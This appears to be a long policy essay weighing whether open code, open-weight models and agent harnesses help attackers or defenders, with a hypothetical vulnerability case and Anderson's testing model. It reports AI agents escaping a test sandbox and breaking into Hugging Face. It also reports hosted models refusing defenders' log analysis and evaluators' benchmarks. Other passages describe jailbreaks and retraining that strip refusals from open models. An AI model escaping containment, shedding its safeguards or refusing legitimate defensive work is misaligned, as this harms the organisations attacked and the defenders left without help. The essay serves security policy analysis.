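# Open code, open model weights and open agent toolchains: do they help attackers more than defenders?

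## What gets published and how it could be misused

Anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code of open-source software, meaning the text that programmers write. Browsers, phones and web servers depend on such software. In recent years AI companies have also put trained models online for anyone to download, and programmers have published software that lets these models act as agents, working through long tasks such as searching a program for security flaws. Both attackers and defenders can use all of this. People disagree about which side gains more, partly because they often don't distinguish between code, models and agent software, or between quite different kinds of attack.

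### Source code, model weights and agent toolchains

The usual standard for open source is the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Definition* (2006). It requires a program to come with source code in the form a programmer would choose to work on. The licence must allow modified versions and must not exclude any person, group or purpose, so an author cannot release a program as open source for defenders only. The licence may require modified versions to carry a different name or version number from the original.

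When a program runs only on a company's servers, outsiders can send it input and look at the output, and the company can watch them do it. Someone who has the source code can trace how the program handles any input, compare versions, build a working variant, or run a private copy and feed it a million malformed files unobserved. Closed programs that people install on their own machines fall in between, because users have the compiled machine code, which is harder to read than source code.

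An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine what it produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale from models no outsider can use, through hosted chat and programming access, to downloadable weights and finally weights released with training data and code. Most models that people call "open source" stop at the weights, so "open-weight" is the accurate name. The difference matters for security because someone who downloads weights can run and alter the model but has no readable text to search for hidden behaviour. The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* also notes that programmers can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from its source, while even a model's creators find its training hard to repeat.

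The downloader does gain freedom from the developer's control. With a closed model, the developer runs the machine and can demand an account, block a request or cut off a customer. De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that rate limits, access controls and monitoring no longer apply once people run the model themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that a downloader can easily disable any filter released with the weights, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer also cannot take the weights back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million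 downloads a month.

An agent toolchain, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?* describes how a harness runs the model's attempted solutions in an isolated environment and has the model try something else when a test fails. A harness for security work might give the model a program's source code, a place to run it, and a rule that only a reproducible crash counts as a finding. Most of its value lies in know-how about dividing up the work and filtering out false alarms. A firm that sells automated security reviews can keep that know-how on its servers and choose whose code it inspects. Once somebody publishes the harness, anyone who obtains it can use it on any program, with any hosted or downloaded model.

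### The life of a flaw

Snapshelf, a small hypothetical open-source program, makes thumbnails of the photographs people upload to websites. Its volunteer maintainer writes a routine that reads the width stated in a picture file, sets aside memory to match, and copies the picture in without checking that it fits. If a file understates its width, Snapshelf writes past the end of that memory. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner did not intend. Forty thousand websites install the program, and nobody notices the flaw for three years.

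Eventually somebody finds the flaw. CISA's *The Patch Factory*, a chart from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists the possible finders as criminals who are already using the flaw, independent researchers, government-funded testers, and the maker's own staff. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maker does not know about it, though the term is also used in other ways. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of flaws, records one common meaning in which the flaw becomes public before the maker is aware of it, and another in which it becomes public before a fix exists. CERT/CC makes the difference precise by asking in what order six events occur: the maker learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users install it, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin.

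Suppose an independent researcher finds the flaw first and makes a small picture file that crashes Snapshelf every time. The file is a proof of concept because it shows that the flaw is real, though the crash gives her no control over the server. An exploit would use the spill-over to make the server carry out an attacker's instructions. If the website runs Snapshelf in a confined account, the attacker needs a second flaw to get out of it, and using the two flaws together is called an exploit chain. In its guide to disclosure, CERT/CC uses "exploit" more broadly, for any software that uses a vulnerability to some effect, even if only to demonstrate that the flaw exists.

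On 1 March the researcher reports the flaw privately to the maintainer. It is no longer a zero-day, because the maintainer now knows about it. He has to check whether the report is accurate, and the flaw receives an identification number and a severity score. He writes two lines of code that compare the stated width with the real one, tests them, and adds them to the public code on 20 March. On 27 March he releases a new version with a security notice.

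From 20 March, anyone who compares the code before and after the change, a technique called patch diffing, can see two new lines about picture widths and infer what flaw they fix. The flaw is now an N-day, meaning that a fix exists but the flaw is still present on every machine without the update. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users' machines. In this example, it begins a week before most users can install the update.

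CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it. The maintainer has fixed the product, but forty thousand instances remain vulnerable until their operators update them. CERT/CC notes in its guide that releasing an update is often only the first step. Some operators will never install it. Others run a photo-album program that contains a copy of Snapshelf and do not know they have it. Remediation covers everything from confirming the report to getting the fix onto the last of these machines.

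### How copies reach users

Snapshelf's code lives in a repository, an online archive that keeps every past version. Anyone may make a fork, a separate copy to develop independently. The maintainer builds the program, translating the source into machine code that users can run, and publishes the result as a release. He usually uploads it to a package registry, a catalogue from which users' computers fetch software by name. Few users read the source or build it themselves. Most download the package and trust that it came from the public source.

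An attacker can break that link at almost any point. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a public framework for protecting software on its way to users, lists real cases at nearly every stage, including a tampered build system, an upload with leaked credentials and a malicious package with nearly the same name as a legitimate one. In the simplest substitution, somebody forks Snapshelf, adds a few lines and builds a package by the normal process, without breaking into anything. The remedy in SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* is for the build service to record which repository the package came from, so that a user's computer can reject a package from the wrong one. This works only if the computer checks the record and knows which repository is the right one.

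Reproducible builds allow a stronger test. Everyone who builds the same source gets identical bytes, so anyone can check a package by rebuilding it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, now pass Debian's continuous rebuild tests.

Models spread in a similar way, with fewer checks. A developer uploads weights to a model hub such as Hugging Face. Other people retrain them, merge them with other models, or compress them to run on ordinary computers, then upload the results. People who run models on their own machines typically use a compressed copy, often from a third party, so the developer's signature on the original weights does not cover what they run. Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded repositories in one popular compressed format in August 2026 and examined the 198 that qualified. None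 gave enough detail for an outsider to recreate the publisher's file and compare the two. The obstacle was mostly missing information: in a trial on four of the repositories, after supplying two settings that the descriptions left out, the researchers recreated seven of eight files exactly. Ordinary malware also appears on hubs. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) found four malicious models in circulation.

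### Routes to harm

An attacker targeting Snapshelf's users might search its open code for an unreported flaw, using a model and a toolchain to do work that once required a specialist. Open weights give him only a limited advantage here, because he may also be able to use a hosted model. Honest maintainers search for flaws too, and the provider struggles to tell them from attackers, a difficulty that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) raise in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Downloaded weights do help an attacker whom the provider would have refused, or who wants to leave no record, and a published toolchain helps one who could not have built his own. The maintainer can run the same search, but he has to find every serious flaw, while the attacker needs only one.

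Attackers don't need to discover a flaw to target people who have not updated. The fix shows where the flaw was, and the attacker has to turn that information into an exploit before users install the update. The attacker mainly needs the public record of changes. Closed programs are vulnerable too, because attackers can get their updates and compare the compiled versions. Open code makes the comparison easier and sometimes allows it earlier, as in the week between Snapshelf's fix and its release. Models and toolchains matter because they affect how quickly attackers can do this work, which determines whether the attack succeeds.

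An attacker can pass off an altered copy of Snapshelf even if the program has no flaws. He takes the genuine source, adds something malicious and distributes a program that still makes good thumbnails. Open code and open weights both make convincing fakes easy to produce. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case in which a skilled team strips a model's safeguards and re-releases it for ordinary users to download. Those users may know exactly what they are getting, but anyone who downloads a trojaned rebuild, a working copy with hidden malicious behaviour, is the victim. Toolchains are attractive targets for the same trick because a harness often holds passwords and permission to run commands. A published toolchain adds little to the attacker's skill here, because altering a copy takes no automated research. He needs a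 name that people trust and a way to get his file in front of them. Closed software can be altered too. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders tampered with the company's own build system.

### Marginal risk

Suppose someone does find the Snapshelf flaw with a downloaded model and breaks into a thousand websites. Publishing the model may have added nothing to the harm, if the same person would have succeeded with a hosted model, an older open one, or a fuzzer, a long-established kind of tool that bombards programs with malformed input. Marginal risk is the extra harm a publication makes possible beyond what attackers could already do without it. Cybernews reported in *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Marginal risk, however, has to be measured, and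 it depends on what alternatives attackers have.

Kapoor and colleagues break the measurement of marginal risk into steps. The analyst names the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, gathers evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily defenders can adapt, and states the assumptions. When they applied this to automated vulnerability detection in February 2024, they judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no attacker who had succeeded at it with an open model, and they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That judgment applies to the models of that time, but the assumption is still worth testing.

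In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss before its release to stop refusing requests and to become as good as possible at hacking and dangerous biology. They assumed an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing. Overall, the retrained model fell short of o3, OpenAI's closed model. In biology it matched or slightly beat rival open models, but the team had not retrained those in the same way, so the test if anything exaggerated what gpt-oss added.

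The baseline for judging a release also rises, because each release adds to what attackers "could already do" and the next is compared only with that higher level. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound. Five releases that each raised the total risk by 10% would together raise it by about 61%, though each increase looked modest on its own.

Marginal risk measures only harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh that harm against the benefits of release, and in security some of those benefits go to the people under attack. When OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because, according to Cybernews, it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones.

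## Three answers to the question

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and promised to publish its weights. US officials began talking about sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

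One side of the debate holds that openness now favours attackers, while the other holds that it favours defenders or at least keeps the two level. Some security professionals think it matters more how fast flaws get fixed. Almost all of the debate is about model weights. Participants cite source code mostly as a precedent and hardly mention agent toolchains.

### Openness favours attackers

The case that openness favours attackers starts from the developer's loss of control once the weights are released. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this as his reason for thinking that open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed models, in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. Closed models can also be exploited. The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the nonprofit Far.ai had found hundreds of universal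 jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can patch those models for every user at once. So people who make this case can accept that closed models are vulnerable and claim only that their developers can fix them.

Removing a downloaded model's refusals also takes little time. In late August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released a small, cheap model called GLM-5.3-Flash. About a week later the software engineer jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, pointed to an altered copy that the organisation DeAlignAI had already published. By DeAlignAI's own account, the copy refused nothing on a standard test of harmful requests. At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that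 simple techniques defeated the full-size model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, points to a deterrent that works even after a jailbreak succeeds. An attacker who jailbreaks a hosted model still leaves a record of his methods and targets on the provider's servers, which investigators could read later. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same family. He thinks eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre processors "in a warehouse somewhere" will run it with no one watching. This is a better argument than the one about refusals, since refusals fail on closed models as well.

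An old complaint is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. Suppose Snapshelf, the imaginary thumbnail program, has a hundred serious flaws that a good model could find, and its maintainer fixes ninety-five. If an attacker searches independently and has a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining five, he has a 97% chance of finding at least one. This somewhat overstates his chances. If he uses the same model as the maintainer, he will mostly find flaws that have already been fixed, and the last five will be hard for both of them to find.

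Even if defenders find every flaw, they still have to install the fixes. *the dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes offence as scaling across weak targets, while defence has to work in each messy setting, among abandoned packages, small teams and ordinary people with phones. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, made a similar point to the press, saying that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If they are right, a tool that helps both sides equally to find flaws still helps attackers more once the flaws are found.

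Finally, a developer that publishes weights can no longer decide who gets access first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by Fasano and colleagues' count. OpenAI also reserved its strongest cyber capabilities for trusted defenders. In an August post, *The Defender's Window*, its president, Greg Brockman, noted that several companies had since released open-weight models only a few months behind the best. He expected the next one to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

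Amodei calls for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not for a ban on open weights. He says the tests should settle whether open models pose an increased risk. He thinks it "at least as likely" that broad access helps attackers more than defenders as the reverse. But his example is from biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence takes years. Defenders can respond faster in software. Snapshelf's maintainer wrote his fix in under three weeks, though getting it installed was slow. Fasano and colleagues address cyberattacks more directly. They judge that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, and add that defenders can benefit too.

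Brockman is even more hopeful. He thinks AI may change the economics of security in ways that fundamentally favour defenders. In a television interview, he said defenders "have an upper hand" because they can find the flaws in their own code first, as Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*. He therefore belongs here only for what he says about the coming months. The case as a whole seems strongest as a claim about the period just after a release, when the capability has spread but the fixes have not.

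### Openness favours defenders, or keeps the balance

Microsoft's July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), grants that developers lose control of weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It calls these "real and distinct risks". It argues that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It adds that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them leaves a few points of failure. Amodei objects to the idea that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more, but the letter claims only that open models broaden defensive capability, which could be true even if they broadened offensive capability just as much.

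This case depends on how hard it is for defenders to get access to closed models. The strongest ones are either unreleased or available only to organisations with advance approval, so *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, from the think tank ORF America, treats open models as the foundation of cyber defence, not a fallback. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* grants that denying malicious actors access may be part of the solution but calls the current restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* extends the argument to toolchains, saying that open models and tooling give defenders the same class of capability attackers can use, which would otherwise be limited to a few well-resourced organisations.

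Even a defender with an account may find that the model refuses to help. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face breach, where a hosted model declined to analyse the attack logs and an open one analysed them. Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, would rather regulate how people use a model than try to make the model itself safe, as one would with a hammer. He also notes that Hugging Face could keep its logs and credentials on its own machines with the open model. Saxe worries about attackers having this privacy, but it is also a reason for a company in the middle of a breach to choose an open model. The Next Web reported that Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, also refused requests from SaferAI's evaluators, so consistently that they could not finish their cyber benchmark.

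The other main premise is that public scrutiny can improve security. The letter's signers say open-source software demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and they expect the same of models. For software, AI may strengthen the argument. The programmer Simon Willison points out that when people pay for AI to search a shared library for flaws, all its users benefit, so open-source libraries become more valuable. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, told Cybernews that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, and that this visibility also allows people to fix them.

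The argument is weaker for weights than for code, because outsiders can test a model but cannot read it like source code. Publishing a fix is also less effective for a model. Snapshelf's users want the fixed version and will install it if they hear about it, but people who want the old model for hacking will keep it even if the developer publishes a corrected one.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defence scales because the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, and their dispute is about what can be copied. A fix to a shared library or a good detection rule spreads easily, but an overstretched hospital may still be unable to install it.

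A more cautious version of the case claims only a balance. In his April 2026 Interconnects essay *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that using a model like Mythos takes the weights, a harness that gives the model effective tools, and the computing power to run it. He guessed that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 processors, at something like $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can afford that than can download the weights. He also welcomed the delay of 6 to 18 months before open developers reproduce what closed ones can do, because he thought it balanced safety and the monitoring of the most advanced systems against room for a useful open-source ecosystem.

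Both brakes have weakened since. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) dates Mythos Preview to April and GLM-5.3 to August, so the delay for this particular skill was under five months. Uren reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the general gap at four to seven months. Saxe's eight processors are much cheaper than Lambert's hundred, and jyn estimates that hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000 will run GLM-5.3-Flash. Lambert had acknowledged that he didn't know, among other things, how much specialist knowledge went into Mythos or how much people could repair with months of private access. He also allowed that releasing weights might become "morally grey" above some threshold of cyber ability.

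### How fast people fix flaws matters more

Burg (2026), in *Today's Cyber Risk Is the Industrialization of Known Weaknesses*, writes that attackers do not need zero-days (undiscovered flaws) to breach organisations, because so many have weak passwords and logins, misconfigured systems and staff who fall for tricks. If that is right, a model that finds new flaws adds to a supply of ways in that already exceeds what attackers need, and restricting such models would do little to protect organisations with these basic weaknesses. But as Burg's word "industrialization" suggests, attackers can also automate the search for known weaknesses, and open models make this easier by providing cheap automation.

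The same people tend to think that good design contains a capable attacker, whoever trained the model. The newsletter EHO Musings compares a powerful model to an earthquake, and points out that the people who put up a collapsed building knew that earthquakes happen. It calls open versus closed weights "a detail" that says very little about whether a system is safe. Gilbert likewise says that whoever deploys a system should check its security, pay for maintenance and make sure someone addresses its vulnerabilities. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, an interview from September, Saxe argues that tighter confinement and people watching the agents, both known practices, would have stopped the OpenAI agents that got out and broke into Hugging Face. He warns that this is true of today's models but may not be in a year.

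He also argued, when GLM-5.2 came out, that defenders using the best models had so far fixed the flaws they discovered far faster than attackers had exploited new zero-days. He therefore thought it perverse to withhold Mythos from defenders. He wants developers to give the strongest models to corporate security teams and the companies that build their tools, even if attackers sometimes get access to those models too.

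Saxe only partly supports the claim that openness is secondary, because he called an open-weight release "the real security emergency". He expects criminals to sell access to private copies, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords, and to use them to break into systems, write malware, find zero-days and run long scams. He doubts that anyone can reverse the spread of these models, so he would rather put the effort into defence. jyn similarly argues that cheap models that will hack on request are already public, so the industry has about a year to use better ones to fix its software. Both agree with Anthropic about the danger and differ from it mainly on how much restriction can still achieve.

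A Lawfare column from May 2026 lists what governments should find out before acting: how many zero-days each new model finds, how severe they are, what older and open-weight models can find, and whether vendors are patching, which is the item this position depends on.

The logic also has a gap, because the speed of fixing matters only relative to the speed of attack. An organisation that updates every month is mostly safe if attackers need two months to exploit a flaw, but it is exposed for weeks if an open model lets them do it in a day. Openness is secondary only if attackers could have reached that speed without an open model.

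### Lambert's prediction and his partial retreat

In the autumn of 2026 Lambert went further than he had in his April essay. In a post headed "Open-weight Mythos in April would've been fine?", he more or less answered yes. He argued that GLM-5.3 had by all measures reached the capability threshold everyone had feared, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was little evidence that much had changed. He thought that if the Mythos weights had become public in April, incidents would have clearly increased, but the effect would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He said the people warning about open weights were in effect making a falsifiable prediction that current open models would cripple digital infrastructure and cause unprecedented harm, and he thought they were "set up to be wrong".

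After a wave of criticism, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, went back to find the warnings he had in mind. All dated from the week Anthropic announced Mythos. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread and that the fallout "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, said Mythos would give attackers zero-days for essentially all the software on Earth, and that "It would be chaos". Lambert thought Mowshowitz's warning was more reasonable than the others.

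None of the three made quite the prediction he attributed to them. Anthropic's "could be severe" would be hard to refute whatever happened. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were talking about Mythos as it stood in April, when defenders had barely started using it. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, Glasswing's participants had had more than four months to look for flaws and get them fixed. A quiet September therefore fits both Lambert's view that the danger was never that great and Anthropic's view that the head start worked. Telling the two apart would require some measure of how many flaws GLM-5.3 could have exploited in April but not in August.

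September had been quiet, but in late October a run of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, which people began calling "Black October", led Lambert to ask publicly whether he had been wrong. He raised the question with his colleague Florian Brand on 25 October (Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*) and answered it in writing on 30 October. He still largely stood by the post but was "nervous" about it, and noted that he is not a cyber expert. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for that. For readers who had not already expected a rough period, the word understated how rough it would be. He wrote that he should have explained what he meant by "fine" and given more credit to those in AI safety who had soberly described a new era of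 instability.

He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. Only the first had happened. He also pointed out that an exploit is one of several steps in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it, but an attacker would still have to get people to open it. Mowshowitz also saw no major damage over the same weeks. In *AI #192* he attributed this to security testers and well-meaning hackers having carried out most of the important hacks, and added, "We are playing on borrowed time."

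Scott Alexander offers a way to hold Lambert's position without denying the harm. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he expects criminals with open-weight models to do billions of dollars of damage. He argues that people can see ordinary crime as it happens and respond, whereas a superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide until it was ready, so waiting for evidence would be foolish. Responding to visible damage is a reasonable standard for criminals, but it is less reassuring for governments, which may prefer to stay hidden in the networks they enter.

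### Who gains from each answer

Anthropic sells closed models and was heading for a public share offering that might value it at a trillion dollars. Critics accused it of attacking open weights to protect its business, and Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban. Axios noted that Google and OpenAI depend on the same business and signed the letter anyway, so commercial interest alone does not predict which position a company takes. Still, Amodei favours tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's output), which would both slow the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Uren relays a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months.

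The letter's backers have as much at stake. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* was first published with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Dell, Hugging Face, several investment firms and the security company CrowdStrike. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August. He credits Microsoft with organising the letter, while Axios credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia does well when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, and that Hugging Face's whole business is a platform for sharing models. Lambert's newsletter and OpenAI also signed. A few weeks later, OpenAI's president warned about what open weights would do to the threat landscape, in a post that recommends OpenAI's own security tools while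 acknowledging competitors. The Chinese developers have an interest in openness too. Z.ai's product director, Zixuan Li, has said his company needs to be open "for people to use our models".

People who say that fixing comes first often sell help with fixing. Saxe recently co-founded the company Abundant Security, and Burg works for the consultancy Kroll. Gilbert's foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter.

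### Where evidence can help

Measurement can help with five narrow disagreements, but it cannot determine how much power a few companies ought to have over a technology, or how much risk is worth taking for the sake of competition.

1. Does it matter whether attackers can see source code? If models search compiled programs almost as well as readable source, a company that hides its code gains little and gives up outside scrutiny. If they do much worse, hiding it buys some real protection, at least until the models improve.

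2. Do fixes outrun attacks? Saxe's favourable record was for zero-days, and he wrote before the autumn. N-days are a harder test, because attackers start with the published fix in hand.

3. What do open weights and published toolchains add to what attackers can already do with closed models? Fasano and colleagues expect a significant increase, Lambert an acceleration. Much depends on how many attackers the closed providers really turn away or scare off, and on how much of a successful attack is owed to the harness and how much to the model.

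4. Are counterfeit and trojaned copies a problem of openness? The letter's signers admit that modified models are hard to trace. But if what a counterfeiter mostly needs is a trusted name and a place to post a download, closed programs should suffer from fakes about as much as open ones.

5. Can defenders use what they find? Glasswing's 10,000 vulnerabilities protect nobody until someone writes the fixes and users install them. Delangue is thinking of defences that copy easily, and Papadatos of a hospital that cannot keep up. A volunteer like Snapshelf's maintainer might get the same model as the attacker, run it on his own code, and end up with two hundred reports and a free weekend to deal with them.

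## When publication helps both sides equally, and when it does not

People were arguing about whether publication helps attackers or defenders long before anyone could download a model. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, showed that opening a program's source code helps both sides equally under fairly standard assumptions about software testing. These assumptions often fail, and his result is useful largely because it lets us work out which side gains when a particular one does.

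### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, which Petitcolas gives in English in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (2023). The best known is that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy steals a full description of it. Only the key has to be secret, and users can easily change it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this principle as "the enemy knows the system".

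Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, points out that Kerckhoffs asked designers to make systems that would stay secure if published, and did not tell them to publish. Programmers often shorten his principle to "no security through obscurity" and take it as a reason to publish code, which goes further than Kerckhoffs did. Schneier thinks publication helps in cryptography because many capable people are willing to examine a new cipher, and because others on the same side are building ciphers and can learn from the mistakes. He would keep missile guidance secret, since few friendly readers could use the information and some enemies could. Snapshelf has plenty of friendly users, but it is doubtful whether it has willing examiners, since anyone could have read its code and nobody noticed the flaw for three years.

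A software flaw is also a different kind of secret from a key. In a comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, a security centre at Purdue University, the computer scientist Ed Felten noted that one can calculate the odds of an enemy guessing a random key but not an algorithm. The same is true of an undiscovered flaw. Gene Spafford, who wrote the post, had helped to popularise the slogan around 1990 and thought people had come to misuse it. He argued that obscurity does protect systems, because it makes attackers work harder, and that most software in use relies on its flaws staying undiscovered. He objected to making secrecy the main protection and to hiding a known flaw indefinitely.

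Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, cited Kerckhoffs to support open discussion of weaknesses in computer systems generally. Open discussion may be the right policy, but the case for it needs a reason to think defenders gain more from the discussion than attackers do, and Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't provide one.

### Anderson's symmetry result

Anderson started from a model engineers use to predict how software improves under testing. Each test is one random input, and each flaw has its own chance of showing up in a test. Testers therefore find the common flaws early, and those that remain are increasingly rare. Studies of IBM mainframes in the 1980s had already suggested that a large system needs about 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours without failing.

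If a test triggers a flaw with probability ε, the flaw survives t tests with a probability of about e^(−εt). Anderson's appendix argues that in a large program that people have tested for a long time, the density of flaws at each ε is close to K/ε. This means there are about as many flaws that turn up once in a thousand tests as flaws that turn up once in ten thousand. K is a constant that reflects how good the code was to begin with. The chance that the next test finds something is then the sum, over all flaws, of the chance that the flaw has survived and that this test triggers it:

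∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t

So ten times as much testing makes the next flaw ten times harder to find. Suppose K = 1, people with access to the source have run 10,000 tests on Snapshelf, and the maintainer has fixed everything they found. The next test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw, whether the maintainer or an attacker runs it.

Now suppose the testers had all worked without the source, and that this made each test λ = 10 times less likely to trigger any given flaw. The 10,000 tests would be equivalent to only 1,000 tests with the source, so more flaws would remain, and somebody with the source would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one on the next test. But the attacker doesn't have the source either, so his chance is ten times lower, or 1 in 10,000 again. In general, his chance is (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t. The λ cancels because hiding the code leaves more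 flaws in the program and makes each one harder to find, by the same factor.

This result assumes ideal conditions, though some readers took it to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. In a revised version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson compared it to the theorem that all well-behaved types of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Governments that sold mobile phone spectrum under slightly different rules raised very different amounts, but the theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions that matter. Anderson's conditions are that a program has enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent, that testers find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found.

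### Breaking the symmetry

Most closed software does not fit the ideal case, because the vendor's own staff can read the code. If they run the 10,000 tests with the source and secrecy slows only outsiders, an attacker's chance per test is K/(λt), or 1 in 100,000, so his job is ten times harder.

Anderson expects this advantage to fade once the product has customers, because they soon do more testing than the vendor. Suppose customers run a million tests without the source and report what they find. Those are worth 100,000 tests with the source. Added to the vendor's 10,000, they bring the total to 110,000, and the attacker's chance falls to 1 in 1.1 million. If everybody had been able to read the code from the start, it would have been 1 in 1.01 million. The vendor's advantage has shrunk from tenfold to about 8%.

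Closing the code may also drive testers away. Suppose Snapshelf's maintainer ran 2,000 of the 10,000 tests and volunteers who read the code ran the other 8,000. If he closes the source and the volunteers leave, an attacker's chance per test, with λ at 10, is 1 in 20,000, which is still lower than the 1 in 10,000 with open code. If he had run only 500 of the tests, it would be 1 in 5,000, and he would have done better to stay open. He breaks even when his share of the testing equals 1/λ. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. At those values, a maintainer who loses his volunteers breaks even only if he was already running between a fifth and a third of the tests.

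The results so far are for one test, but attackers differ in how many they can run. Under the same assumptions, if defenders have run t tests and fixed what they found, an attacker who then runs a tests will find K × ln(1 + a/t) flaws on average, and his chance of finding at least one is 1 − (t/(t + a))^K. For K = 1 that chance is a/(a + t), his share of all tests run. He has a 50% chance if he runs as many tests as the defenders, 9% if he runs a tenth as many, and 91% if he runs ten times as many. Whether the code is open makes no difference if λ slows both sides equally. The quality of the code does matter, since at K = 5 the attacker who runs a tenth as many tests as the defenders has a 38% chance instead of 9%.

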